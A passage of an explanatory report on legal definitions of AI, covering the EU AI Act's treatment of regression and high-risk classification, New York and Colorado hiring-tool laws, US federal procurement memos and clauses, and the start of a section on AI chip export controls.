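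Whether the regression is an AI system is arguable. The Commission names logistic regression among the methods outside the definition, and banks have read that as an exemption for their scoring models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the exclusion covers regression only where it serves to speed up or improve some other calculation. A few paragraphs later, the Commission contrasts such improvements with adjustments to a system's decision-making model, and using a regression to make decisions about people involves adjustments of that kind.

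ICCL's argument about recital 12 is also stronger than the Commission's. According to the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of the three should be enough. The Commission accepts that regression infers but denies that it goes beyond basic data processing, which is hard to reconcile with the recital. Finding three numbers from 50,000 loans looks like learning on a small scale. The Commission also calls a spam filter trained on labelled emails an AI system, yet an engineer can build such a filter with logistic regression, a method the Commission excludes elsewhere.

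Some of the industry's reasons for excluding software from the Act are weaker than they look. Advisense's *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025) says that a regression with hand-picked variables and fixed coefficients is probably outside the Act because it lacks autonomy and adaptability. But adaptability is optional under Article 3(1), and the Commission interprets autonomy so broadly that almost any program that produces its own output qualifies.

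The classification also depends on how the regression's variables are chosen and prepared. Banks usually divide a variable such as income into bands before running the regression, which is called binning, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* reports that software often does some of this automatically. If the Lyon bank let software choose the variables and the bands, the case for calling the whole tool an AI system would be considerably stronger. In the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (April 2026), banks and insurers defend excluding stand-alone regression, but they accept that regression can be part of an AI system if other components select or transform its variables in ways that fixed rules do not determine, or if the system keeps retraining itself.

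As of December 2026, an ordinary regression scorecard is probably not an AI system under the Commission's guidelines, but probably is one under the Act's own text. A bank can cite the guidelines, but the law firm blog Data Protection Report warned in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that market surveillance authorities and courts might not follow them.

### Should the technique matter?

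A points table can treat part-time workers unfairly, just as boosted trees can, so the Lyon applicant has no reason to care which program the bank used. Critics object that the exclusions depend on factors that have little to do with such risks. ICCL calls the Commission's reasoning "bizarre" because how long people have used a method has no bearing on whether it belongs in the definition. If anything, decades of use could mean that a biased method has affected more people. ICCL published this criticism in February 2025, and the sentences it quoted are still in the version the Commission adopted that July.

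The financial industry responds that a law on AI must have a limited scope. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), issued a month after the political agreement on the Act, describes credit scores as mostly the product of traditional techniques, including logistic regression and decision trees, and warns against disrupting them. Such lobbying probably had some effect. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, credits itself and other financial groups with helping to move the Commission towards a narrower reading.

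The German Banking Industry Committee gives the most developed defence of excluding regression from the definition. It argues that anyone can see how much each fact contributed to a regression's score, and that the same applicant always gets the same result. Supervisors already require banks to validate such models independently, record changes and test the models against what later happened. A second set of rules, it says, would therefore cost money and draw officials' attention away from less predictable systems. These are decent arguments for lighter duties on regression, but they are less convincing as a reading of Article 3(1), because neither transparency nor existing supervision is among its seven elements. The committee also treats classical expert systems as outside the definition, while the Commission lists expert systems among the techniques that count.

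The definition does seem to need some lower limit, and recital 12 clearly requires one. The dispute is over how much software it needs to exclude. The Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because the Act's serious duties depend on risk. This slightly overstates the point, since Article 4 requires anyone who provides or deploys an AI system, even a spam filter, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. A broad definition would therefore place very little burden on the owner of a harmless spreadsheet. For a scoring tool whose use is already on the high-risk list, however, the definition decides whether the high-risk duties apply.

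EU data protection law shows that a legal test need not depend on the technique a program uses. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency calculated how likely people were to repay and left the lending decisions to banks. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly on" it. By that reasoning, all three Lyon programs could be making automated decisions about the applicant, although only one is clearly an AI system under the AI Act.

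### Later guidance, the Digital Omnibus and the courts

The German committee wrote its paper because it had seen signs that the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, might be reconsidering the exclusion of regression. It also mentioned that some national supervisors were struggling to interpret the definition. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems appeared less than four weeks after the paper. They repeat that a system must meet the definition in Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk, and refer readers to the existing guidelines on that definition. They neither confirm nor withdraw the exclusion of regression.

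Banks received some help with the later steps, such as deciding when a system counts as assessing creditworthiness. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), observes that the difficulty often lies in the earlier step of working out which of a bank's programs are AI systems and where each one begins and ends. It adds that a later modification could bring a program into scope. The Lyon bank might run its regression for years without any duties under the Act, then become subject to all of them because an update let software choose the income bands.

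The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties, did not change the Act's definition of an AI system. In Article 3, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefines "safety component" in point 14 and adds definitions for smaller companies. The Omnibus also restates a data rule for high-risk AI systems developed without training models. That rule would be pointless if only machine learning counted as AI, so it supports the view that the definition covers some systems built from human knowledge.

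The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 3(1) yet. The first two cases about the Act both came from the Sofia District Court. In one, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the automatic calculation of the fees fell under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems. The 17 questions in that case, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), do not concern the definition of an AI system. The other case, between two insurers, is more relevant to the definition. Its first question is whether a high-risk AI system can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert witness write a report. If the court answered yes without distinguishing automated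 outcomes from elements of AI, it would make the distinction that recital 12 draws between AI and ordinary automation less clear.

Smith (2026) argues in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case can succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least for now. In the phone bill case, Article 86 may not apply at all. Software that multiplies minutes by a price follows rules that people wrote, so on the Commission's reading it is probably not an AI system.

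## How do laws classify AI by what it is used for?

Once software meets the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, its purpose determines whether it is high-risk and therefore subject to the Act's heavier duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or has one of the uses listed in Annex III. New York City and Colorado also regulate AI by use, but their laws depend much more on how much a tool affects an actual decision than on what its maker intended.

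### The product-safety route

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale. Some product laws let a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead. The Digital Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when they build high-risk AI into a product.

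The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Convenience, efficiency and user assistance don't count as safety functions. Suppose a surgical robot contains two AI systems. One stops the arm when it gets too close to an artery, and the other learns how each surgeon likes the screen laid out. The first is a safety component, but the second almost certainly isn't.

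A factory robot might have the same emergency stop. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, legislators moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and for most purposes the Act does not apply directly to Section B products. The robot's maker will instead have to follow machinery law, which should eventually include similar requirements.

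The duties for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028, eight months after those for the uses in Annex III. Late standards contributed to the postponement, and most are still missing. The European Parliament reports that only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the duties until their designs change significantly. However, the European Commission notes that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change.

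### Annex III and the provider's intentions

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. To count as high-risk under the annex, a system must match a specific use within one of these areas. For employment, the uses are recruiting people and managing those already hired, for instance by deciding on promotions or monitoring performance. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can amend it without a new act of Parliament and Council.

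The EU AI Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before it goes on sale, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

The same algorithm can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. A program that ranks candidates for a recruiter is high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission puts a program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker outside Annex III, provided that only the jobseeker sees the results. The Lyon bank's boosted trees are a high-risk system when they score people but not when they score companies. The Commission also excludes scoring an owner whose personal creditworthiness backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. This exclusion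 looks too broad, since the owner could lose a house because of the result.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of Annex III. The Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change what the system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider whose system falls under Annex III can still claim an exemption by showing that the system meets one of four conditions. The examples below come from the Commission's draft, and some are slightly simplified.

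| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership number against the official register | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Auditing completed eligibility checks for consistency | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
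| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system has to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt, and the provider doesn't have to prove separately that it is harmless. But the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also interprets them in light of a general requirement that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

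An AI system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from it. The rule also protects people other than job applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions could meet the third condition for the exemption, but it doesn't qualify because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

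Providers can't avoid the test by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. If several components together influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system, and an exemption for any one component doesn't exempt the whole system.

### A ranking tool and a summary tool

The Dublin firm's ranking tool would not qualify for the exemption just because recruiters could override its scores. The Commission classes a similar product as high-risk because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. The ranking is also almost certainly profiling, since it uses personal data to predict how well someone would do a job. If so, the tool could not be exempt even if it met one of the four conditions.

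Suppose the firm removes the ranking and sells a tool that condenses each CV to five lines for a recruiter to read. None of the Commission's recruitment examples is a summary tool. However, Annex III refers to systems that "analyse and filter job applications", and the Commission considers analysis alone sufficient if it affects who reaches the next stage. The Commission accepts that converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories can be preparatory, but does not accept this for "competence profiles that condition shortlisting". Software that displays an unaltered employment history may not fall under Annex III at all, but a summary alters the history by leaving something out.

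A tool that copies job titles, dates and qualifications from a job application into fixed fields is probably exempt. It is high-risk if it evaluates the applicant, for example by writing that someone with a two-year career break has a patchy record and shows little ambition.

The difficult version is accurate, neutral in tone and free of judgement: "Eleven years in retail, most recently as shift supervisor. Career break 2021 to 2023." But it omits the bookkeeping certificate, so the applicant might not get an interview for a job that involves handling accounts. The omission matters if the recruiter doesn't open the full CV, and a recruiter with 900 applications mostly won't. The firm could instruct users to always read the original, but the Commission warns that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

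A summary that a language model writes for a specific vacancy is probably high-risk, because choosing what is relevant to the job is close to assessing the applicant's fit for it. A summary written without reference to any vacancy is more likely to count as preparatory. Relying on that is still risky, since the Commission says the system's output must not materially influence the decision.

The draft isn't entirely consistent in how it treats similar tools. It exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search. But it classes a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases and other sites by criteria the recruiter enters, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. A recruiter who enters the same criteria in the exempt database could get much the same list of names.

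### An agent with no stated purpose

Intended purpose works as a test for a hiring tool but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. Suppose a company advertises an agent that can do "any office task" and never mentions recruitment. A retailer tells it to read 300 applications and pick ten. On a literal reading of Article 3(12), the agent is not high-risk because the provider never specified hiring as a use.

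The European Commission rejects that reading in its draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The agent would then be high-risk before the retailer bought it. Forbidding use for hiring in the terms of service would not help the provider if its advertisements showed the agent sorting CVs.

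This interpretation stops providers from avoiding the Act by being vague, but it fits poorly with the Act's wording. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose, so it is awkward to infer that a use was intended because it was foreseeable. The interpretation is also very broad, since nearly every general chatbot can compare two CVs and would be high-risk unless its provider had clearly ruled out that use.

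A provider's obvious response is to exclude hiring in all its materials. Under Article 25, a customer who then uses the agent for hiring has changed the agent's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. The retailer in the example would have become a provider by typing one instruction, and would have to answer for the system while knowing nothing about its training. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

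It is also hard for agents to qualify for the exemption. One step in an agent's work, such as renaming files, may be a narrow procedural task, but the European Commission assesses linked actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

### How often is the class unclear?

In March 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, sorted 106 AI systems from company departments into the classes of the draft Act. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide on the remaining 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These figures are out of date because the study came before the final text of Article 6 and the Commission's examples. The sample also included only systems used in business, so it doesn't represent all AI.

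The Commission's draft guidelines should settle many of the easier cases, but they are not binding. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* (2026) gave 23 June as the deadline for comments, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

### New York City's Local Law 144

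New York City's law on hiring tools took effect before any of the EU's high-risk duties. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law covers an "automated employment decision tool", defined in the part CIO Dive quotes as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling" or similar methods. The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Because the definition includes statistical modelling, a logistic regression can qualify as such a tool in New York even though the European Commission would exclude it from the AI Act.

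Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity category by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, auditors flag a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination.

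The words "substantially assist or replace" sound broad, but the city interprets them narrowly. According to FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole criterion or the most significant one, or if it overrides a human decision. Suppose a New York shop chooses between finalists by giving the Dublin tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and references 25%. The law applies. If the shop swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies to that choice, although the score can still tip a close decision. (The shop would probably still be covered if it used the score alone to decide who gets an interview.)

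The test therefore depends on something only the employer knows. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* points out that employers can consider themselves not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role, and describes state bills that would close this gap.

It also makes compliance very hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would experience. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

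These numbers don't show whether the 373 employers without an audit report broke the law. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, but it may also not use an automated tool, or it may give more weight to an interview than to the tool, in which case it doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so anywhere from none to all of the 373 could be violators. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Employers that did post something are also hard to judge. At least five of the 18 with an audit report had no notice that the students could find, but an employer may publish an audit out of caution for a tool that the law doesn't cover.

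The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the audit, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA. This is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the students' count, because the auditors and the department reviewed the same companies. The 17 instances may not all be breaches, however, and one company may account for several of them.

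The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain, so an employer that stays silent is less likely to face complaints, whether or not it is complying. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city has promised to improve.

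The EU avoids part of this problem by requiring providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption to register their systems, so authorities can look up who has claimed it. But a provider that concludes its product isn't an AI system, or has no use listed in Annex III, doesn't register, and its absence from the database is as ambiguous as a missing notice in New York.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first AI law was much closer to the EU's. The 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as employment and education, and imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using such a system. *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (Constangy, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state law of its kind. The law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that legislators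 postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the replacement, said the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The replacement applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027.

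Colorado's second law has narrower requirements than its first. It drops the category of high-risk AI and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines this as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate outputs such as predictions, rankings and scores. The definition doesn't require the technology to learn or infer anything, so it doesn't depend on whether a program is AI. The Lyon bank's points table, which falls outside the EU definition because a manager wrote its rules, seems to fit this one once somebody runs it on a computer.

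A tool must also "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). This test sounds easier to meet than New York's. A score weighted at 35% can materially influence a hiring decision without being the most significant criterion, so the shop that avoided Local Law 144 by swapping its weights might still be covered in Colorado. Regulators and courts will decide how much influence is material.

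Colorado's 2024 law would have required risk management and impact assessments before a decision was made. The new law's duties apply around and after the decision. Companies must tell people about the technology, explain adverse outcomes, let people correct their data and provide meaningful human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects can challenge the result, but only after missing out on the job, and a biased tool may go unnoticed if few applicants bring challenges.

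## What do governments count as AI when they buy it?

A government can regulate AI as a customer by buying software only from suppliers that accept certain terms. Its contracting officers then need a definition of AI that they can apply to a product in a catalogue. The US government took most of its definition from a defence law.

Section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019 became law in August 2018. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, reproduces the text. Slightly shortened, it lists five things that "artificial intelligence" includes:

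1. systems that work in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from data and improve;
2. systems that solve tasks calling for human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or communication;
3. systems meant to think or act like a person, including neural networks;
4. sets of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
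5. systems meant to act rationally, such as software agents and robots that pursue goals by perceiving, reasoning and acting.

A product has to fit only one of these. A simple thermostat arguably fits the first, since the weather is unpredictable and nobody supervises the device. Dalton argues that this breadth suited a department that wanted to coordinate and fund many kinds of project, but that the text may cover conventional automation. The text also doesn't specify how much oversight is "significant".

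Congress wrote the five-part list for section 238 alone. The same section required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), so the list looks like a stopgap. Other drafters still used it, and Aspen Digital, which compares legal definitions of AI, describes it as the one most often adopted unchanged by reference.

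### Fixed rules are out, simple models are in

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, applies section 238(g) to most of the executive branch. Its director, Russell Vought, issued two memos on 3 April 2025, one on using AI (M-25-21) and one on buying it (M-25-22). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memo on use, adds instructions for interpreting the definition's five parts. It excludes robotic process automation, which is software that clicks through forms as a clerk would, and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". A system can still count as AI even if it has few parameters, uses a basic type of model or learned from little data.

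The main question is whether a computer derived any of the rules from data. If a US agency used the Lyon bank's three credit-scoring tools, the boosted trees and the logistic regression would count as AI, although the European Commission would exclude the logistic regression. The points table and the simple thermostat would not count. A straight line that a spreadsheet fits through past sales probably would count.

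OMB's instructions are harder to reconcile with section 238(g) for systems that reason from human knowledge. A traditional chess engine pursues a goal by planning, which is in the fifth part of the definition, but people wrote all its rules. OMB can't amend a statute by memo, though an agency will presumably follow OMB. Some expert systems could therefore count as AI under EU rules but as ordinary software for US federal agencies, while the reverse is true of regression.

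### The word-processor exception

The memo on buying, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), has a narrower scope. It uses the definition of "AI system" in the Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law. The Act's definition covers software built mainly for AI and software with AI integrated into it, but excludes any "common commercial product" that has AI built into it. Its examples are word processors and map navigation systems.

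Before using the exception, agencies have to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A standard word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling meets both criteria. A version customised for the agency would not count as widely available, and a word processor that people use primarily for its AI would probably not count as having substantial other purposes.

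If a product is covered, the contract must permanently bar the supplier from using the agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's consent. The contract must also let the agency test the system regularly and protect the agency from being locked in to one supplier. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals of older contracts after that date. It does not cover national security systems or AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its own work.

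Some exception of this kind is necessary because nearly every purchase of office software would otherwise need a specialist review. But the exception depends on how ordinary the product is, and an ordinary product can handle the same sensitive documents as a specialised one.

### Separate terms for language models

Later rules partly close that gap by regulating language models wherever they appear. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memo that implemented the order in December 2025 as M-26-04, applies these requirements to any large language model an agency procures, however the agency will use it. The order defines a large language model as generative AI trained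 on "vast, diverse datasets" that can answer prompts in natural language, but it gives no figure for "vast".

M-26-04 has no exception for word processors, and agencies must also ask for information about models inside other software they buy. At a minimum, a supplier provides an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. The rules are optional for models an agency gets under a free open-source licence. The Department of Energy (2026) has told its contracting staff to put the memo's principles into new solicitations. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

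The newest terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many other agencies buy through. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause published in March, used the statutory definition of an AI system, including its exception. A June redraft applied only to language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA released the final wording at the end of September, effective 19 October. The final clause is a class deviation, a departure from the normal acquisition regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

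The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain a language model. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the model must be a "material feature" of the product, and government data must go into or come out of it. Between March and October, the clause came to cover fewer kinds of technology but a wider range of products. It can now cover an office suite, but it doesn't cover a system that finds damage in photographs of bridges unless that system also has a language model.

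The GSA's AI clause also treats models differently depending on how open they are. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, partly because the clause might exclude open-source AI. The final version doesn't make contractors pass requirements about foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. Models with only public weights don't get this exemption.

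### An office suite gains an assistant

Suppose an agency signs a contract for a standard office suite in January 2025, with an option to renew every January. The suite checks spelling and suggests words. In June 2026, an update adds an assistant that drafts memos and summarises email, at no extra charge.

The update alone does not trigger the purchasing rules, because they apply to new orders, renewals and contract changes. The agency could have an AI assistant for seven months before it has to revisit the terms.

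| Rule | Is the assistant covered? | When the rule reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, buying AI | Probably not, while it comes as part of an ordinary suite | If the exception stops applying, at the next renewal or new contract |
| M-26-04, language models | Yes | As soon as practicable, and before the January 2027 renewal at the latest |
| GSA clause | Yes, if it is a material feature and handles government data | New contracts from 19 October 2026; existing ones if the contracting officer decides to change them |
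| M-25-21, using AI | Yes | From the first day staff use it, though the heavier duties depend on the use |

The exception in M-25-22 no longer applies if the supplier sells the assistant as a separate licence, because AI is then the primary purpose of the purchase. The exception also looks doubtful at the next renewal if staff have come to open the suite mainly to have the assistant write for them, even if the software hasn't changed.

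Vought advises agencies to consider requiring suppliers to give notice before adding AI features. Such notice would help here, but the advice concerns contracts for AI systems, and in January 2025 this contract was for a word processor.

### High-impact AI

The heavier duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, a category that replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories (Wiley, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, 2025). AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, safety, or access to jobs and public services. The memo lists 15 groups of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on benefits.

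An agency must test high-impact AI before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a chance to appeal. Since April 2026, it has had to stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices, except for limited pilots and uses with a waiver.

Under M-25-22, buyers should predict whether a product is likely to have high-impact uses, and tell bidders where practicable. This is difficult for a general assistant, which could be used to summarise a lunch menu or an asylum file. M-25-22 also paraphrases the test for high impact as "the primary basis", while M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". The paraphrase is stricter, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one. M-25-21's wording should prevail, because M-25-22 relies on it for the definition.

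*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) sets out the views of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Screening job applicants is on the presumed list, but Kupor considers that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the application and justifies the decision from the underlying record. This can be true even when software scores and ranks candidates, provided that each score traces back to the agency's adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers.

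The Dublin firm's ranking tool would almost certainly be high-risk under the EU AI Act whether or not recruiters review its output. A US agency could use the same tool and document that it is not high-impact. However, Kupor treats the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the output, regardless of the written procedure. The same applies to using AI to draft a job description that nobody properly checks.

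This test is closer to what matters for applicants than a label on the software, but it is hard to verify. The official is supposed to be someone who would have reached the same result from the source documents. A file can record that the official would have done so without proving it, especially when there were hundreds of applications. The agency makes the determination itself, though M-25-21 requires it to publish a summary.

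### What the federal inventory counts

Agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) governed the inventories that agencies had to post by 28 January 2026. The guidance uses the definition of AI in section 238(g), so agencies can't rely on the word-processor exception for AI systems to leave a use out.

OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of AI collectively, but any high-impact use needs its own entry. The 20 include using AI tools in word processors and planning routes with AI map applications. Congress gave both kinds of product as examples of what is not an AI system. The list also includes drafting documents, generating code and unlocking a phone by face.

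For example, 40 offices in a department might use the new assistant to draft documents, and one of them might also use it to recommend which benefit claims to reject. The drafting is a single certified item, however many offices do it. The recommendations need an individual entry if they are a principal basis for the decisions. The department would then have one individual entry, instead of the 41 it would have if each office had to list its drafting separately.

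The inventory's totals are a poor measure of how much AI the government uses, partly because they omit the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, most research, and automation that follows only human-written rules. If agencies adopt Kupor's reading of "principal basis", the number of uses counted as high-impact can fall while they keep using the same tools.

### Canada, the EU and the UK

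Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, so its scope mostly doesn't depend on what counts as AI. The techniques it names include rules-based systems and regression. Federal departments must follow it when they use such a system, whether bought or built, in administrative decisions about people or businesses. They complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives the system a level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for review, explanation and human involvement.

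If a Canadian department used software to award grants from a points table like the Lyon bank's, the directive would apply. In the United States, the same software would fall outside M-25-21 because people wrote its rules. An assistant that only drafts internal memos is AI under section 238(g), but it makes no decision that the Canadian directive covers. Canada's test seems better for protecting applicants but less useful for controlling what a supplier does with government data, because an assistant can leak data without making any decisions.

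The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI are based on the AI Act. A Commission-supported group of public buyers updated them in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary and bind a supplier only if the buyer puts them in the contract. A public lender unsure whether a regression is an AI system could include them, and the supplier would owe the contractual duties whether or not it is one.

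The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government bodies to publish records of algorithmic tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. A chatbot on a tax website needs a record, but an assistant that tidies up civil servants' meeting minutes generally doesn't. The standard informs the public about tools in use and does not set terms for buying them.

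### Do procurement codes identify AI?

Government procurement codes mostly don't identify AI as a separate category. The EU's Common Procurement Vocabulary, last revised in 2008, has codes for software packages and IT services but no general code for AI. The US Product and Service Codes sort purchases into categories such as business application software, which may or may not contain AI.

A new code would help only with purchases that are mainly AI. US contracting officers report the code for whatever makes up most of a contract's value, so the office suite would still be coded as office software after its update. People who want to measure government spending on AI therefore tend to search contract descriptions for keywords. These searches miss AI inside ordinary products and pick up conventional software that suppliers advertise as AI. Searches of US contracts now also have to include the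 new official term, "Super Intelligence".

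## Which chips count as AI chips under export controls?

US export controls identify AI chips without defining AI, and far more precisely than procurement codes identify AI software. Under the control list, a chip's score depends on how much arithmetic it can do per second and, below a certain speed, on how much it can do per unit of chip area. A chip with a high enough score needs a licence for China even if the buyer will use it only for weather forecasting. An exporter can usually calculate the score from a data sheet, which leaves much less room for dispute than a word like "infers". But chip designers can calculate it too, and Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, has repeatedly designed products to fall just outside the limits.

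### How the control list works

In the EAR's Commerce Control List, the 3 in 3A090 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Category 4 covers computers and the letter E stands for technology, so model weights were numbered 4E091 while they were on the list.

Products on the list can still be eligible for export. An exporter matches a product to an entry, then checks whether the entry requires a licence for the destination and whether an exception applies. If a licence is needed, BIS reviews the application under a published policy, which may set a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or neither. BIS can therefore make a chip much easier to export without changing what counts as a controlled chip.

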